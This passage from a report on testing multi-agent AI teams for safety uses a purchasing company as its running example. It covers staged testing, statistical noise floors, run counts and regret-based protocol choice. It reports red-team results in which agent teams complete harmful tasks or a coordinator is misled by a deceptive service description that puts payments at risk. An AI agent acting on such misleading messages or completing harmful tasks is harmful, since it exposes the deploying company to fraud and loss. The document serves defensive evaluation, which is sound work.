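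| Agents misjudge what others know | A specialist assumes that the executor has the phone number | Withhold a fact from one agent and see whether another supplies it |
| Individual goals conflict | Each specialist rushes to spend the shared budget on its own department | Give the agents competing goals and too little money |

In their own example of a spreading error, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and a procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. They suggest inserting this error in a simulation, adding up the money it wastes, and timing how long a manager takes to trace it back to the chart. The purchasing company could do the same with the misread invoice.

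Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real harm than the last. The purchasing team might start with invented invoices and a simulated bank, then work in an isolated copy of the company's systems. A pilot could follow with small real invoices and a person confirming every payment. In full operation, the company would keep monitoring for known failures and give staff a way to report new ones. A good pilot doesn't prove that the team is ready, because the extra supervision can hide failures that appear once it is removed.

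At every stage, the company also has to ask whether its tests are valid, which Reid and colleagues break into five questions:

- Do the tests cover the cases that matter, such as forged invoices as well as genuine ones? (Content validity)
- Do the scores predict results in real use? (Criterion validity)
- Do they measure what they are supposed to measure? Counting messages that express agreement, for example, may say little about coordination. (Construct validity)
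- Does behaviour in a simulation carry over to other settings? (External validity)
- What happens if the test is misleading and the company relies on it? (Consequential validity)

A language model can help read the logs, but only if the company checks its judgements against those of human readers. Reid and colleagues recommend repeating that check after any meaningful change to the team of agents or to the model that reads the logs. They also recommend that the people who attack the system in tests be independent of its developers, who have deadlines to meet, or at least have an incentive to find real faults.

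### Telling a better protocol from a lucky one

A fair comparison gives each protocol the same models, tools, facts, invoices and total compute budget. With a larger budget, a team might do better only because it read every invoice three times. The company may also want to compare the protocols at their normal cost, since that is what it will pay. It should run each protocol more than once, because models can respond differently to the same input.

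Even a careful comparison can mislead if it stops after one round. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 two attempts at each of 100 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. They tried three versions of the system. In the "pull" version, each attempt began with a summary of earlier failures. In the "intercept" version, the software added a warning when an agent repeated an action from a failed attempt. The third version did neither.

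On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to report, so the three versions should have performed about equally. But pull succeeded on 27 tasks where intercept failed, and intercept succeeded on 9 where pull failed. This 18-point gap was statistically significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.012). Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suspected that the pull software was slightly changing the agent's behaviour. When they repeated all 100 tasks, intercept was ahead by 3 points, and they withdrew their claim that this explanation was established. A company that had stopped after the first round could have chosen pull for an advantage that its summaries of earlier failures couldn't have caused.

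The noise floor is the difference measured between versions that should perform equally. The cleanest estimate comes from comparing intercept with the version that had neither feature, because both did nothing on the first attempt. They differed by 10 points in the first round and 0 in the second, or 5 points across both rounds (95% confidence interval −2 to 12).

These figures don't carry over to other systems. In smaller tests with 30 tasks each, the gaps were about zero for airline customer service and ranged from 3 to 20 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the shop tasks. The purchasing company therefore has to measure its own noise floor, for example by running the same protocol twice on the same invoices and comparing the results as if they came from different protocols. It should do this for both violations and ordinary success, since Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured only success.

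In a collection of ten published gains from coordination, seven were below 12 points. That is a reason to repeat the experiments, but it isn't evidence that the gains are false, because the ten results came from different models, tasks and measures.

Averaging over all tasks can also hide a real effect when the protocol can act on only a few of them. Suppose only 10 of 200 test invoices have a new bank account. A rule about new accounts that prevents five wrong payments lowers the overall violation rate by only 2.5 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend scoring a coordination mechanism separately on the tasks where it can act. When they did this for two mechanisms, they detected no benefit from either, but they had too few tasks (28 to 35 per comparison) to rule out a benefit.

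### How many runs are enough

Suppose a protocol completes *n* independent test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a protocol has no violations in n test runs, the upper 95% bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. GPT-5.4 working alone completed none of the 160 harmful coding tasks in the tests by Hagag and colleagues, so its true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 1.9%. A purchasing team with 100 violation-free payments could have a violation rate as high as 3%, or 300 violations among 10,000 invoices. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a violation.

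Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, to allow for the difference between simulation and real use. If the test had no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor. Multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate would be more cautious. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement. With a factor of 3 and 300 clean runs, which give an upper bound of 1%, the company would plan for a violation rate of 3%.

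Comparing two protocols takes more runs than checking one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs per protocol is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true violation rates.

| Violation rates | Independent runs per protocol |
| --- | --- |
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |
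| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Running both protocols on the same invoices can reduce the number of invoices needed, because those on which both protocols succeed or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison. If the violation rates are 5% and 10% and the protocols get different results on 10% of the invoices, about 310 invoices are enough.

Repeating a few invoices many times is a poor substitute for having more of them. Suppose the company runs 43 invoices ten times each, and the results for the same invoice have a correlation of 0.5. The 430 runs then contain about as much information as

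430 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 78

independent ones. Some repetition is still necessary to measure the noise floor, but most of the budget should go towards different invoices. The test set should also contain far more forgeries than the company normally receives, since a random sample might contain none. The company can correct for this when it combines the results.

### Choosing when no protocol wins everywhere

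The tests may show that one protocol is safer for some work and another for the rest. Hagag and colleagues' results for GPT-4o can illustrate the choice. Suppose a company must choose a star, a chain or a mesh of four specialists before it knows whether they will mostly use a browser or write code.

A protocol's regret in an environment is how much more harm it does there than the best available protocol:

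*R*(*p*, *e*) = *H*(*p*, *e*) − min *H*(*q*, *e*), taken over all protocols *q* on the shortlist

where *H* is harmful-task completion. A cautious company can choose the protocol whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret.

| Topology | Harm, browser | Harm, coding | Average harm | Largest regret | Average ordinary success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 24.3% | 24.0 points | 72.8% |
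| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 25.0 points | 75.6% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 3.1 points | 67.5% |

The mesh is safest in the browser and the star is safest in coding, but choosing the mesh adds at most 3.1 points of harm, while choosing the star could add 24. The mesh also has the lowest average harm. Its drawback is that it completed 81.0% of ordinary browser tasks, compared with 97.6% for the star.

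Adding the desktop results doesn't change the choice. Harm there was 9.1% for the star, 15.9% for the chain and 13.6% for the mesh, which brings average harm to 13.7% for the mesh, 19.2% for the star and 24.8% for the chain. The mesh's largest regret rises to 4.5 points, but this reflects only two more harmful tasks out of 44 than the star.

These averages treat the three kinds of work as equally important. If *b*, *c* and *d* are the weights a company gives to browser, coding and desktop work, the mesh does less harm than the star when

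24.0*b* > 3.1*c* + 4.5*d*

With no desktop work, the star is better only if the browser accounts for less than about 11% of the total. The weights can also reflect severity. If a company does as much browser work as coding, the star is better if a completed harmful coding task does more than about 7.7 times as much damage as one in the browser. The chain is never the best choice, whatever the weights, because the mesh did less harm in all three environments.

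The single agent belongs on the shortlist because including it changes the result. It completed 10.0% of the harmful browser tasks and 9.4% of the harmful coding tasks, for an average of 9.7%, which is lower than the mesh's. Its average success on ordinary tasks is also higher, at 75.5%. Its largest regret is 3.0 points, while the mesh's increases to 11.2 points when the single agent is included. The mesh does less harm than the single agent only if browser tasks make up more than about 79% of the work.

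If the comparison also includes a team in which a planner gives an outline to one executor, that team ties with the single agent. Both have an average harm of 9.7% and a largest regret of 5.0 points in browser and coding work, though the single agent has slightly higher ordinary success. Regret therefore depends on which alternatives the company includes, and a small regret doesn't mean that a protocol is safe. The company should first exclude any protocol that exceeds its maximum acceptable rate for a serious harm, then use regret or weighted averages to choose among the rest.

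For the purchasing team, the weights should reflect how often each kind of invoice arrives and how much a mistake would cost. If the differences between the remaining protocols are no larger than the noise floor, the company has little reason to pay for a team and could use the single agent. If direct messages clearly reduce the number of wrong payments without leaving many more invoices unpaid, they are worth the extra cost.

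### What current tests miss

Many published attacks on agent teams don't show whether the team structure contributed to the failure, so a company has reason to be cautious about relying on published tests to save work. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of agent teams. Of the 21 that studied an attack with a single-agent equivalent, only six compared the team with one agent. Another kind of comparison keeps the team but changes the relation between agents being studied, for example by removing a message route. This comparison suited 36 of the works, but only 12 included it.

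The numbers are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the works calculated an "attack success rate", but they counted different events. One test might count an agent that accepts a false message, while another might count only a completed theft. Twenty works examined complete records of what happened, but only one of these reported which events depended on which. Forty-two of the 44 works kept the team's membership fixed, so they offer little guidance for a marketplace where agents come and go.

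In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) traced attacks from a misleading message to its effect on the task. They built 975 pairs of tasks in finance, healthcare, logistics, research and travel. The two tasks in each pair differed in one property that a participant with valid credentials controlled, such as how a service described its abilities.

In one example, a misleading description leads a coordinator to ask the wrong service whether a batch of payments has been approved. The payment agent may accept the answer and prepare the batch, or check the evidence and keep the batch on hold. The attack on the coordinator succeeds in both cases, but it puts money at risk only if the payment agent accepts the answer.

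Across three models, these local attacks often succeeded at least 90% of the time, but they led to real consequences for the task at rates ranging from 7.1% to 100%. A test that checked only whether the coordinator was misled would have missed this difference. Better records also made it much easier to identify the responsible agent. The identification score, which balances false accusations against missed culprits, rose from 29.7% with the transport protocols' own logs to 95.5% with evidence that linked each message to the later decisions that used it.

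Liu and colleagues also tried a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. On finance tasks with one model, it reduced local attack success from 86.1% to 53.8% and the rate of consequences from 65.5% to 31.2%, but agents completed fewer tasks. The tests excluded stolen credentials and agents that conspire, so a company that worries about either needs further tests.

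The purchasing company can apply the same method to a forged letter asking to change a bank account. It should record which agent read the letter, which recommendation relied on it, whether the executor requested the payment and whether the tool carried it out. Repeating the test with a matching genuine letter would show whether the team avoids fraud by checking accounts or just by refusing every change.

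### When to test again

Reid and colleagues recommend retesting any agent after a software update, and they note that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. In the desktop results with GPT-4o, the single agent did less harm than the star, the chain or the mesh. With GPT-5.4, it completed five harmful tasks, while the star and the mesh completed three each. That gap is too small to establish a new ranking, but it gives the company good reason not to rely on the old one.

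Running hundreds of tests after every small change may cost too much. The company could keep a fixed set of invoices, including every forgery or mistake that has caused trouble, and run it after each update. The full comparison is worth repeating if the results move by more than the noise floor, or if the new model will handle serious harms that the fixed set barely covers. The company should hide some of the invoices from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the prompts until the team passes those cases.

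Deployers need to revisit the list of harms whenever they give the agents a new tool or task. For example, if the agents start ordering goods as well as paying for them, the old invoice tests will not show whether they order too much.
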